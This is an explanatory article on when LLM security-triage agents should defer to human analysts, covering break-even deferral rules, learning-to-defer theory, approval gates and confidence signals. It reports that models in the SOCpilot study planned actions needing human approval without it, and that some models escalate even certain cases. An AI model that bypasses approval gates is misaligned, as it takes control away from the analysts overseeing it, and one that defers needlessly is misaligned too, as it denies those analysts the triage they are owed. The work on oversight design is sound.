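# When an AI security agent should defer to human analysts: escalation policies learned from analyst feedback

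## What does an AI agent do in a security operations centre, and what does it mean to defer?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools an organisation uses to watch its computers, networks and accounts for signs of attack. Most of its work starts with alerts, the warnings that appear when recorded activity matches a detection rule. Triage is the first decision on each alert, whether to close it as harmless or investigate further. Agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this triage. They search logs, look up addresses, reach a conclusion and write it down. Some can also close an alert without any person seeing it, so a centre needs an escalation policy, a rule for which alerts an agent may close and which it must hand to an analyst.

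### One alert, by hand and with an agent

Suppose an employee's account signs in from Hamburg at 9:00 and from Singapore at 9:40. Nobody travels that fast, so a detection rule fires in the centre's SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from across the organisation. The alert becomes a ticket and waits. The median wait is 23 minutes, according to *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for the vendor Prophet Security.

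A tier 1 analyst then picks it up. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which tier 1 does the first triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 handles forensics and hunts for threats that no rule caught. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer view of tier 1 work, based on fourteen months of fieldwork during which two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's centre. A typical ticket there required a series of lookups. The analyst checked an outside address against threat-intelligence services, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, used another tool to turn that machine's network address into a device name, and used a fourth to connect the device to a person. Each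 system had its own login and query language. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of it making judgements.

For the Singapore login, the analyst would want to know whether the address belongs to the company's own remote-access service, whether the employee has used that device before, and what the account did next. If the employee's traffic left the remote-access network in Singapore, the rule correctly detected the pattern, but there was no attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls such an alert a benign trigger, which can be recognised only with local context. The analyst writes a note and closes the ticket, or passes it to tier 2.

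Banstola and colleagues built an agent to do the lookups. The analyst gives it a ticket number. It retrieves the ticket, works out what information it still needs, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating these steps until it can draft a report. Its tools can only read, so a bad run wastes time but changes nothing. The analyst then checks the draft and closes the ticket. Analysts reused the agent's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. This is encouraging, but it comes from one centre where experienced analysts chose when to use the tool. Reusing a report's text is also weaker evidence than finding its verdict correct.

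In that design every case still reaches a person. An agent with more authority can also close tickets automatically, removing them from the queue if it judges the login harmless. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees that already uses a language model to triage "impossible traveller" logins like this one.

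The extra step means the two possible mistakes have very unequal consequences. If the agent escalates a harmless login, an analyst loses some time and sees the error. If it closes an alert about a real attack, the alert may get no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, and the intruder carries on.

### Why centres want fewer alerts in front of people

Kohgadai reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and a mean close to 1,000. A Ponemon Institute survey of 649 North American practitioners, commissioned by the vendor Crogl and reported by CIO Dive, found an average of 4,330 a day, of which organisations investigate 37%. Kohgadai and Crogl both sell AI for handling alerts. The two averages differ by a factor of four, which is unsurprising because a few very large centres dominate any mean. The median is therefore probably the better guide to an ordinary centre.

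Even 100 alerts a day are a lot to investigate. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that the most common size of a centre is ten full-time staff. Kohgadai's respondents reported a median of about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation. At that rate, 100 alerts take 75 hours, which is more than nine eight-hour shifts every day, and a team of ten in most cases also has to cover nights and weekends. At the upper end, *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (SANS, 2026), a paper sponsored by another vendor, calculates that 4,500 daily alerts at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts.

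So the average organisation in Kohgadai's survey leaves about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored later proved to matter. Yet nearly all alerts are harmless. In Lemon (2025), *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large centre in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts had any link to a true attack. They define alert fatigue by its effects on analysts, who leave a growing share of alerts undecided, mistake harmless alerts for malicious ones, or become less accurate as a shift goes on. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert or skimming by severity label, and a careful attacker can use either habit to avoid notice.

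Security operations centres have adopted AI quickly and rather informally. In a survey of 444 practitioners by the security training institute SANS, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, and 36% had made them part of a defined workflow (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*). Without a defined workflow, whether a person checks the output depends largely on individual habit.

### Verdict, deferral and response

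The Singapore ticket involves three separate decisions. The verdict is whether someone stole the password or there is an innocent explanation. Deferral is whether to let the agent's verdict stand or have an analyst decide. The response is what to do, which might be locking the account, forcing a new password, telephoning the employee or doing nothing.

An agent's confidence in its verdict is separate from whether it should respond on its own. It can be almost certain of an attack and have no permission to lock anything. It can also be quite unsure when the sensible response would do little harm if the verdict were wrong. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that wrongly locking an account is no great matter, since an administrator can unlock it the next day, while another thought any automated action was too risky. Both opinions are about the response, not the accuracy of the verdicts.

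Kohgadai's survey asked about verdicts and responses separately. For verdicts, 57% require a person to review every one before closure. For responses, 44% let the AI recommend actions that a person carries out, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions itself, 13% extend that to medium-risk actions, and 13% allow it only to read and triage. Confidence also varies across the tasks involved in reaching a verdict. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) asked 536 professionals where they had confidence in AI decisions without human involvement. For threat classification, 49% did, compared with 37% for alert triage and 30% for confirming that a threat is real. These figures reflect opinions about accuracy, not measurements of it, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security. In an interview for Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley attributed the pattern to the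 tools being good at structured problems and weak at novel ones that depend on context.

The distinction between the verdict and the response matters when someone later reads the records. An analyst who agrees that the login was an attack but leaves the account open to watch the intruder has confirmed the agent's verdict and overruled its response.

### Two reasons to escalate

Two such logins might both produce alerts that should go to a person, but for different reasons. In the first, the account sets up a rule forwarding all its mail to an outside address minutes after signing in from Singapore. The agent has a verdict, and the analyst's job is to confirm it and contain the damage fast. In the second, the agent finds nothing but an unfamiliar device, and it cannot search the system that holds the employee's travel bookings. The agent defers only in this second case, where it has no verdict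 worth acting on and the analyst supplies what is missing, perhaps with a single phone call.

Many systems give both the same label. In ALERT-BENCH, the test that Tsegai and colleagues built, an agent can only dismiss an alert or escalate it. A prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also has two outputs, escalate and close, but its trial used six synthetic alerts, far too few to show the effects of using a single label. A single label is defensible for running a queue, since an alert either leaves tier 1 or it doesn't, but it causes problems when a policy is trained on analysts' decisions. Suppose the analyst closes both logins as harmless. The agent was wrong about the first, but its doubt about the second may have been reasonable. If both are recorded as false alarms, a policy trained on those records will learn not to escalate when it is unsure.

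ALERT-BENCH also gives some evidence of how agents handle doubt when they have no way to report it. Tsegai and colleagues ran five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result means only that one search found nothing. An output for "not enough evidence" would fit such cases, though the experiment does not show whether the agents would have used it.

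### Counting the outcomes

An alert is either a real attack or harmless, and the policy either sends it to a person or closes it, which gives four possible outcomes. The table gives the counts for AIDA, the improved agent that Tsegai and colleagues designed after their first experiment, and for the agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of incident-response agents. The AIDA counts are calculated from the published rates. The *SIR-Bench* counts are averages over ten runs, with every "real threat" verdict counted as a hand-over.

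| Outcome | AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues | Agent in *SIR-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack, sent to a person (true positive) | 218 | 461 |
| Real attack, closed (false negative) | 7 | 14 |
| Harmless, sent to a person (false positive) | 12 | 85 |
| Harmless, closed (true negative) | 1,010 | 234 |
| All alerts | 1,247 | 794 |

Recall is the share of real threats that the policy sends to a person. It is about 97% for both agents (218 of 225 for AIDA and 461 of 475 for the other agent). Precision is the share of hand-overs that were real threats, which is 95% for AIDA and 84% for the other agent. Coverage is the share of cases the agent decides without a person, which is 82% for AIDA and 31% for the other agent. Much of that gap in coverage comes from the test sets, because real attacks make up only 18% of the cases in AIDA's test set, ALERT-BENCH, but 60% in the other agent's, SIR-Bench.

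Neither mix of alerts resembles a working queue. AIDA escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts. At that rate, analysts would receive about 117 false alarms from a queue of 10,000 alerts containing one real attack, the proportion in the large centre that Ndichu and colleagues cite. Precision would fall below 1% even if recall stayed at 97%. The recall figure is also very little evidence of how well AIDA detects attacks that use stolen passwords, because all but five of the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH came from two web-server rules that fire on scanning.

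An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be right. An agent that reports 99% confidence in every verdict can have excellent recall, but its confidence is useless for deciding which cases to defer because it is the same for every case.

Recall is also the hardest of these measures to obtain outside a test, because it requires knowing about attacks among the alerts the agent closed, and nobody reopened those tickets. In Bromiley's survey, 25% of practitioners said they track recall, 37% precision, and 45% savings in time and cost. A centre that tracks only savings could miss many attacks without seeing any sign of them on its dashboard.

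### What practitioners want, and what they fear

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners who would work beside such agents. They came from 17 organisations and included analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers (staff who attack their own organisation to test it). The participants listed possible uses for language models, ranked them by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then had to argue against it.

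They were keenest on language work, such as writing incident reports and summarising threat intelligence. They also wanted help with triage, especially from a model with information about the centre's history. They repeatedly complained that general-purpose models lack local knowledge. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, a reasonable mistake because large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious without information about the backups.

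Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews. The same manager said that when a model works, people start skipping reviews because skipping is easier, and eventually the model is making the decisions without anyone having chosen that. Another participant described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most participants preferred assistance to automation, and a majority wanted models to lean towards false alarms. The preference for false alarms is hard to reconcile with the alert figures. A model that passes every doubtful alert to analysts rebuilds the queue that the centre bought it to shorten, so the centre eventually has to consider how much analyst time each review takes.

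These are the perceptions of volunteers who were interested in language models and mostly from Western Europe. Their low opinion of models for incident analysis may soon be out of date. Thurner and colleagues suggest that the organisational problems, such as scattered and poorly connected data, could last longer.

### Closed cases as a record of agreement

One security chief in the study imagined a tool that would compare each new alert with historical ones and recommend an action based on past responses. No participant had such a tool, but the data needed for one accumulates wherever analysts review an agent's work. In the university centre, the logs kept the agent's evidence and conclusions, and the ticketing system kept the analyst's final report. Comparing the two shows whether the analyst accepted or overruled the agent's verdict on each ticket.

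A precedent is a past incident stored with the analyst's response. For the Singapore login, it would include the alert, the agent's findings and verdict, how the analyst closed the case and, ideally, why. Precedents can show how often similar logins proved malicious and how often analysts disagreed with the agent about them. The rate of disagreement bears more directly on deferral. If the agent called ten similar logins harmless and analysts agreed every time, there is little reason to interrupt anyone about the eleventh. If analysts overruled it on four of the ten, the eleventh should probably go to a person, however confident the agent is.

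## When is an analyst's review worth its cost?

Deferring to an analyst is harder to justify when analysts have overruled the agent on only one in fifty similar logins. A review might take twenty minutes, and most reviews will change nothing, but occasionally one will stop an intruder. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much harm an error does, and how much analyst time a review takes.

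### The break-even point

Suppose the agent is about to close an alert as harmless. Let p be the probability that its verdict is wrong, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Closing the alert then has an expected cost of p × E. If analysts never made mistakes, deferring would cost R whatever the answer turned out to be. The agent should therefore defer when

p × E > R,

which is the same as saying that p is larger than R/E.

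Suppose a review takes twenty minutes from an analyst paid $60 an hour, so its cost, R, is $20, and an error by the agent costs E, or $2,000. The agent should defer when its chance of being wrong is above R/E, which is 1% here. It should therefore defer if that chance is 2% and close the alert if it is 0.5%.

Analysts do make mistakes, of course. If the analyst reaches the wrong answer with probability a, deferring costs R + a × E, and the condition becomes

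(p − a) × E > R.

If the analyst's chance of error, a, is 0.5%, the agent's chance of error, p, must exceed 1.5% rather than 1% for a review to be worth its cost. If the analyst would be wrong as often as the agent, no review is worth paying for, however unsure the agent is.

The agent's and the analyst's chances of error both depend on the case. An agent that cannot search the travel bookings might have a 10% chance of misjudging the Singapore login, while an analyst who calls the employee has almost none. The same analyst might do no better than the agent on an alert from a cloud service that nobody in the centre knows well.

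Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives an equivalent condition for a small language model that can pass its task to a stronger one. The small model hands over when its estimated chance of success falls below q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's chance of success, γ is the cost of the hand-over and L is the cost of a wrong answer. Substituting 1 − p for the small model's chance of success, 1 − a for q, R for γ and E for L gives the condition above. Shaikh also considers an agent partway through its work. The cost of the remaining steps is a reason to hand over sooner, but the next step may settle the question, which is a reason to wait. So an agent that is unsure about a login should usually run a quick search that could resolve the doubt before interrupting an analyst.

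### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the rule in modern notation as abstaining when the probability that the best answer is correct is below 1 − λ, where λ is the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. In the alert example λ is R/E, or 0.01, so the agent answers only when it is at least 99% likely to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that for a language-model agent with calibrated probabilities this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost.

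Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every refusal, regardless of who answers instead. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that fixed penalty with one that depends on the performance of the person who receives the case. In one of their examples, a model is poor at recognising a melanoma that lacks pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They called this approach learning to defer, and proved that rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the human decision-maker has the same loss on every example.

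Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the objective in a general form. There are two functions to learn. The classifier h gives a verdict h(x) on a case x, and the rejector r decides who answers, with r(x) = 0 for the classifier and r(x) = 1 for the expert. The goal is to choose both so as to minimise

L(h, r) = 𝔼[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

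Here y is the true answer, m is the expert's answer, and ℓ and ℓ_exp are the losses from relying on the classifier and the expert, respectively. Each 1{…} equals one when the condition inside it holds and zero otherwise, so every case incurs exactly one of the two losses. 𝔼 is the average over cases. The aim is to minimize the average combined loss of the agent and the analyst, counting the agent's errors on cases it keeps and the analyst's time and errors on cases the agent passes on.

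The break-even rule follows if ℓ is E when the agent's verdict is wrong and zero otherwise, and ℓ_exp is R, plus E if the analyst is wrong. The expected loss for one case is then p × E without review and R + a × E with it, and the best rejector picks the option with the smaller expected loss. If ℓ_exp is the same constant for every case, the objective reduces to Chow's. If R is zero and E is the same for all errors, the agent should defer whenever the analyst is at least as likely as the agent to be right.

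### Most worthwhile reviews change nothing

With the costs that gave the 1% threshold, closing 1,000 alerts that each have a 5% chance of a wrong verdict would produce about 50 errors and cost $100,000. Reviewing them all would cost $20,000, so the agent should clearly defer. Analysts who make no mistakes would still confirm the agent's verdict in about 950 of the 1,000 cases.

When analysts confirm the agent's decision in 95% of reviews, each error they catch costs 400 dollars of analyst time to find and would otherwise have cost 2,000. At these prices, a group of similar cases is worth reviewing until the confirmation rate passes 99%. But the reviews are likely to seem wasteful to analysts, who usually agree with the agent, and a manager who sees the 95% rate on a dashboard may decide that the agent asks too often and loosen the policy.

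An escalation is therefore unnecessary if its expected benefit, before the review, was worth less than the analyst's time. Neither the outcome of a single review nor the confirmation rate of the whole queue is enough to determine this. A queue with a 95% confirmation rate might consist entirely of cases with a 5% chance of error, all worth deferring. It might also be half cases with a 10% chance of error and half cases with none, so that half the reviews are wasted. The useful comparison is between R/E and the rate at which analysts overrule the agent within each group of similar cases.

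An analyst who approves everything without reading it produces a 100% confirmation rate and makes exactly the agent's errors, so a equals p and the review is worth nothing. A centre needs some independent check on the verdicts to tell whether a high confirmation rate reflects automatic approval or a reliable agent.

### Finding the two prices

The cost of a review is easier to estimate than the cost of an error. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of a review by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly pay, and the cost of an error by projecting the business lost when customers leave after a mistake gets through. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. Under the basic rule of escalating only when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review, the system should escalate when its verdict has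 more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The paper's own formula counts a missed error as a cost and a caught error as a credit, which halves the threshold to 32%. Both figures are far above 1%, and a threshold borrowed from another industry could be badly wrong in a security operations centre.

In security, E is hard to estimate. In the large centre mentioned earlier, about 0.01% of alerts had any link to a true attack. If a missed attack costs 2,000 dollars, the expected loss on an average alert there is 20 cents, too little to justify a 20-dollar review. If a missed attack costs a million dollars, the expected loss is 100 dollars and every alert is worth reviewing. If an agent investigated first and caught 97% of attacks, the expected loss would fall to about 3 dollars, and closing the alert would again be cheaper. The conclusion changes twice under assumptions that reasonable people could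 defend. E is also only the extra damage from closing this alert now, which is less than the cost of a whole breach because later alerts may expose the same intruder.

Setting the prices does not ensure that a language model will act on them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models everyday prediction tasks, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each prompt included the typical accuracy of such predictions, and the model chose whether to act on its own prediction or escalate. They estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models. Those two would tend to escalate even when told that the prediction was certain. Neither model size nor model family predicted this threshold.

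Two of the models were then told that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, which puts the correct threshold at 75%. Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%, and reached 78.8% when it could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini's share rose from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% with more reasoning. These are small models, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Still, comparing p with R/E takes one line of ordinary code, so there is little reason to leave it to a model's judgement.

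That code would still need a good estimate of p, the agent's chance of error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If an agent understates its chance of error by three percentage points and uses a 1% threshold, it will close every case with a true chance of error up to 4%. At 4%, the expected loss is 80 dollars, while a review would cost 20. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that Chow's single threshold stops being optimal once the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Its experiments used satellite and aerial images, but the method seems easy to apply to security alerts. A security centre could use one threshold for login alerts and a stricter one for malware if the agent's estimates are worse for malware.

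### Three ways to state the goal

To minimise expected cost, a security operations centre must put a price on both errors and reviews. If it cannot agree on those prices, it can instead set a limit on missed threats and let the agent close as many alerts as that limit allows, or fix the hours analysts have for reviews and use them where they prevent the most errors.

To see how the three goals differ, suppose the agent is ready to close 1,000 alerts in a day. The chance of error is 0.1% for 800 of them, 0.8% for 150, 5% for 40 and 30% for the last 10. Closing everything would lead to an average of seven errors and cost $14,000, while reviewing everything would cost $20,000. The table is based on the same prices as before and on analysts who make no mistakes.

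| Goal | Reviews | Expected wrong closures | Total cost | Verdicts confirmed on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 50 | 2.0 | $5,000 | 90% |
| At most one expected wrong closure | 175 | 1.0 | $5,500 | 97% |
| At most 30 reviews | 30 | 3.0 | $6,600 | 87% |

All three policies defer cases in the same order, from most to least doubtful, and differ only in where they stop. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) prove this in general in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* for three related goals: minimising cost, answering the most cases within a limit on the error rate, and minimising the error rate while answering a minimum share of cases. For each goal, the best policy ranks cases by expected loss and applies a cut-off, choosing at random among ties if necessary. A centre can therefore build one good ranking and decide on the goal separately.

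The last column of the table shows that confirmation rates can be misleading. The policy with the fewest reviews has the lowest confirmation rate, which makes its escalations look the best chosen, but it is also the most expensive of the three.

Minimising cost is appropriate when the harm is limited and familiar, such as a junk email reaching one mailbox or an account being locked by mistake. A centre sees enough of these cases to estimate E.

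A limit on missed threats makes sense when nobody can credibly put a price on the harm, or when a regulator or the board has already decided what is tolerable. REFINE, a system that turns analysts' corrections into written instructions, sets that limit at zero. The limit has to apply to the share of real attacks missed. Franc and colleagues analyse a limit on the share of closures that are wrong, which would be useless in a centre where one alert in 10,000 matters, because an agent that closed every alert unread would be wrong only 0.01% of the time.

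Most centres have a fixed review budget on most nights, because the number of people on shift is already set. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) limits how often a system abstains because the bottleneck may be how fast people can process the cases it passes on. Fraud teams have the same constraint. Alves (2023), in *FiFAR*, built a public dataset of 50 simulated fraud analysts with workload limits, because researchers had often left such limits out. But the budget is a poor guide to how many analysts a centre should have. In the example, the thirty-first review would go to a case with a 5% chance of error, so it would save an expected 100 dollars for 20 dollars of work. Within a shift, R also rises as the queue grows, because each new case delays the others.

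### Actions that need approval whatever the estimate says

The break-even rule covers closing an alert. Some responses need a person's approval even when the verdict is almost certainly right.

Suppose malware is running on the server that processes a company's payments, and the agent proposes to isolate the server from the network. Even if the agent is 99.9% likely to be right about the malware, isolation will stop the payments. The probability p measures only the chance of a mistaken verdict, but acting on a correct verdict can also be very expensive here. Someone has to weigh an hour without payments against an hour of malware, and the alert contains little of the information needed to do that.

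If a mistaken action would cost 2 million dollars and a review costs 20, the agent may act alone only when its chance of error is below 0.001%. To show an error rate that low with 95% confidence, a centre would need a record of about 300,000 such actions without a mistake, and no centre isolates that many production servers. An approval gate, a fixed rule that a person must consent before a certain type of action, avoids relying on a probability that nobody could check. Lin and colleagues similarly argue for withholding whole classes of irreversible operations according to risk. A coarse but reliable restriction may limit the worst harm when finer estimates of confidence are inaccurate. The gate has to come before the action because a person consulted afterwards may have nothing left to decide.

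Designers of response systems differ on when an analyst should review an action. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) scores each possible action as 0.7 times its value in containing the attack minus 0.3 times its impact on the business. It sends plans with a high projected impact to an analyst and may carry out the rest itself. In one worked incident, it ranks isolating a finance workstation (0.599) above disabling the user's account (0.498). The incident takes place on an invented network of 50 machines, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for schools and colleges, where many people may share one network address, so blocking the wrong one can cut off a whole group of legitimate users.

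### SOCpilot's test on real incidents

The best evidence on whether language models follow approval requirements comes from *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026). The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 200 closed incidents from a financial institution's security operations centre. The models' response plans could include five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outgoing address and restoring a machine to service. Isolation and restoration required approval. Each model wrote two plans per incident, one with the centre's rules in the prompt and one without, for a total of 800 plans.

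A separate rule-based checker, which used no language model, then deleted from each plan any isolation or restoration that had no approval in the record. It deleted 431 restorations and 35 isolations, 466 actions in total.

Including the rules in the prompt had opposite effects on the two models. The share of GPT-5.2's plans with a violation fell from 54% to 47%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 36% to 87% and stayed near that level in three repeat runs. Barbieri and colleagues do not identify the cause, but a written instruction to respect a gate clearly could not replace software that enforces it.

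Two other results are weaker than they sound. The analysts' own records showed no violations in 200 incidents, but the study had no approval logs and inferred approval from the tasks the analysts had recorded. Barbieri and colleagues also report that the deletions never removed a step the analysts had taken, but inferring approval this way made that result close to guaranteed. The deleted actions match, in kind and number, the gated actions that the models proposed and the analysts had not taken. The study also covers a single institution, and its two other rules, on compulsory containment and on collecting evidence before restoring a machine, never applied.

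### Autonomy that grows with trust

A fixed gate treats a new agent and a proven one alike. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose a sliding scale instead:

autonomy = 1 − (w₁ × complexity + w₂ × risk) × (1 − trust).

Every quantity lies between 0 and 1, and the centre chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. Trust is itself a weighted average of how well the agent explains its work, how well it has performed and how certain it is. A record of analysts agreeing with the agent would count towards past performance. The result corresponds to one of five levels.

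| Level | Autonomy score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | Nothing; analysts do all the work by hand |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Rank alerts and recommend actions |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Prepare responses, but wait for approval of critical ones, such as isolating an important server |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Carry out defined tasks and involve analysts in exceptional cases |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Handle whole incidents, with periodic audits |

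The levels are useful vocabulary, but the formula needs more caution. Suppose a task has complexity 0.8 and the maximum risk of 1, and both weights are 0.5. With trust at 0.5, the autonomy score is 0.55, which is Level 2, so the agent waits for approval. With trust at 0.9, the score is 0.91 and the agent acts alone, even though nothing about the server or the payments has changed. At full trust the risk term disappears, so the formula cannot represent an approval requirement that stays in place however good the agent's record is. Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with an assistant in a simulated network and do not offer a way to measure risk or trust on a common scale.

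A centre could combine the two approaches. The more it trusts the agent, the more reversible actions it could let the agent take alone, while keeping a short, fixed list of actions that always need approval.

### Do fixed gates flood analysts?

Gates ignore the estimate, so they generate requests even when there is no doubt. Analysts who receive too many requests will approve them without reading, and an attack can spread while a request waits. Mohsin and colleagues call the delays from requiring a person at every step "automation bottlenecks."

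The SOCpilot figures partly support the objection. If the checker had sent the 466 actions to analysts for approval, they would have received more than one request for every two plans. Over 90% of the requests would have been about restoring a machine, a step that the analysts' records did not show in any of the 200 incidents. Barbieri and colleagues compared the two treatments and found, unsurprisingly, that passing the actions on left the plans with more proposals that did not match the analysts' work.

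A gate doesn't have to send every bad proposal to an analyst. Software can delete proposed actions that make no sense at that stage of an incident, so that analysts review only those that might. But if it deletes a good proposal by mistake, nobody will see it. Gates also apply to actions, not alerts. Since nearly all alerts are harmless, a short list of gated actions should come up far less often than alerts do.

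The design of Huynh and colleagues goes further and varies the approval requirement with the risk. Fixed rules, not the language model, assign each alert a risk level. Low-risk activity goes on a watchlist and moves up a level if it keeps recurring. Medium-risk cases wait for an administrator. High-risk cases may go straight to containment if the centre's policy allows it, provided the block is time-limited and reversible and a second check confirms that the address is not protected. These cases can skip review because delay does the most harm there and a temporary block is easy to undo. Isolating a payments server would not meet those conditions and would still need a person's approval.

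This answer is sensible, but little evidence supports it so far. In laboratory tests, the rules routed all 30 borderline cases as intended, and the system processed 100 queued events without creating an unintended block. However, the alerts were simulated, and the tests did not measure how many requests an administrator would get in a working week or how carefully anyone would read them.

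## Can the agent's own confidence tell it when to ask?

The break-even rule compares the cost of a review with p, the chance that the agent's verdict is wrong. The easiest way to estimate p is to ask the agent. When it is about to close the Singapore login case, it can attach a confidence score to its verdict, and ordinary code can send the case to an analyst if the score is too low. It is harder to get a score that drops when the verdict is wrong than to get a score at all.

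### Five signals and how to compute them

The simplest signal is a percentage stated by the agent. The prompt includes an instruction to end the report with a verdict and a confidence, and the centre's code closes the alert only if the verdict is "harmless" and the confidence is at least, for example, 90%. This adds one line of output and works with any model. But as Lin and colleagues report in their review of the research, models tend to give high, round numbers, and training on people's preferences may reinforce this.

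Measuring agreement takes more work because the centre has to run the same investigation several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words. Agreement is the share of runs that reach the most common verdict. If eight runs out of ten call the login harmless, agreement is 80%, and the agent would defer under a rule that requires 90%. The randomness is needed so that the runs can differ. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) repeated one model's triage with the randomness turned off, and all 169 verdicts stayed the same, whether they were right or wrong.

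Independent runs can make the same mistake. One of the five agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested took the majority verdict of several investigations, and like the other four it missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. It used the votes to choose a verdict, not to decide when to defer, so this doesn't directly test agreement as a signal for deferring. But for every attack it missed, most of the investigations had reached the wrong verdict. Having an agent check its own decisions worked worse. One design that did this corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into errors, and another corrected 25 but introduced 132.

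Token probabilities come from inside the model. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability and then choosing. If the question is "Is this an attack?" and the answer must be yes or no, code can read the confidence from the first token:

P(attack) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If the model puts a probability of 0.03 on "yes" and 0.57 on "no", the result is 5%. The centre might close alerts below 1% and defer the rest. For longer answers, a common score is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token it wrote. A higher score means more doubt. Some providers do not reveal these probabilities, so some agents cannot use this method.

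A centre can also train several classifiers on past alerts and defer whenever their votes split. The L2DHF study, on learning from analysts when to defer, has a four-classifier baseline. *When to Trust the Map* (2026), on vulnerabilities in cars, is one of several works that favour combining signals, and argues that no single judgement from a model is reliable enough. But the best security test of combining signals had discouraging results. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) studied fast models that screen web requests and pass suspicious ones on. For the same number of harmless requests escalated, adding disagreement between a model's answers to differently worded questions caught fewer attacks than using the model's confidence alone. No pair of models did significantly better than the better model in the pair.

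The last signal is an explicit "uncertain" verdict, which the agent can give instead of "malicious" or "harmless". The agent defers whenever it gives this verdict. The centre has no threshold to adjust, because the model in effect sets its own.

### How often agents choose "uncertain"

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a workflow with this third verdict. One call to a language model chooses searches of the logs, another summarises the results, and the last returns either a verdict or a request for one more round of searching. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and attached it to two half-hour stretches of logs from the same web server, one from an attack and one from a quiet period. Each of four models investigated each stretch 100 times.

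| Model | Attack: "malicious" | Attack: "uncertain" | Attack: "harmless" | Quiet: "harmless" | Quiet: "uncertain" | Quiet: "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 2% | 3% | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 6% | 0% | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 15% | 4% | 52% | 48% | 0% |

GPT-5-mini gave no wrong verdicts, but it would save analysts no time because it would send them every harmless alert. It triggered a second round of searching in 98 of its 100 quiet runs and still returned "uncertain" afterwards. Claude 3 Haiku, with the same prompt, closed 89% of the quiet runs and none of the attack runs. How often "uncertain" appears therefore depends heavily on the model, and a centre that switches models may change its escalation policy without meaning to.

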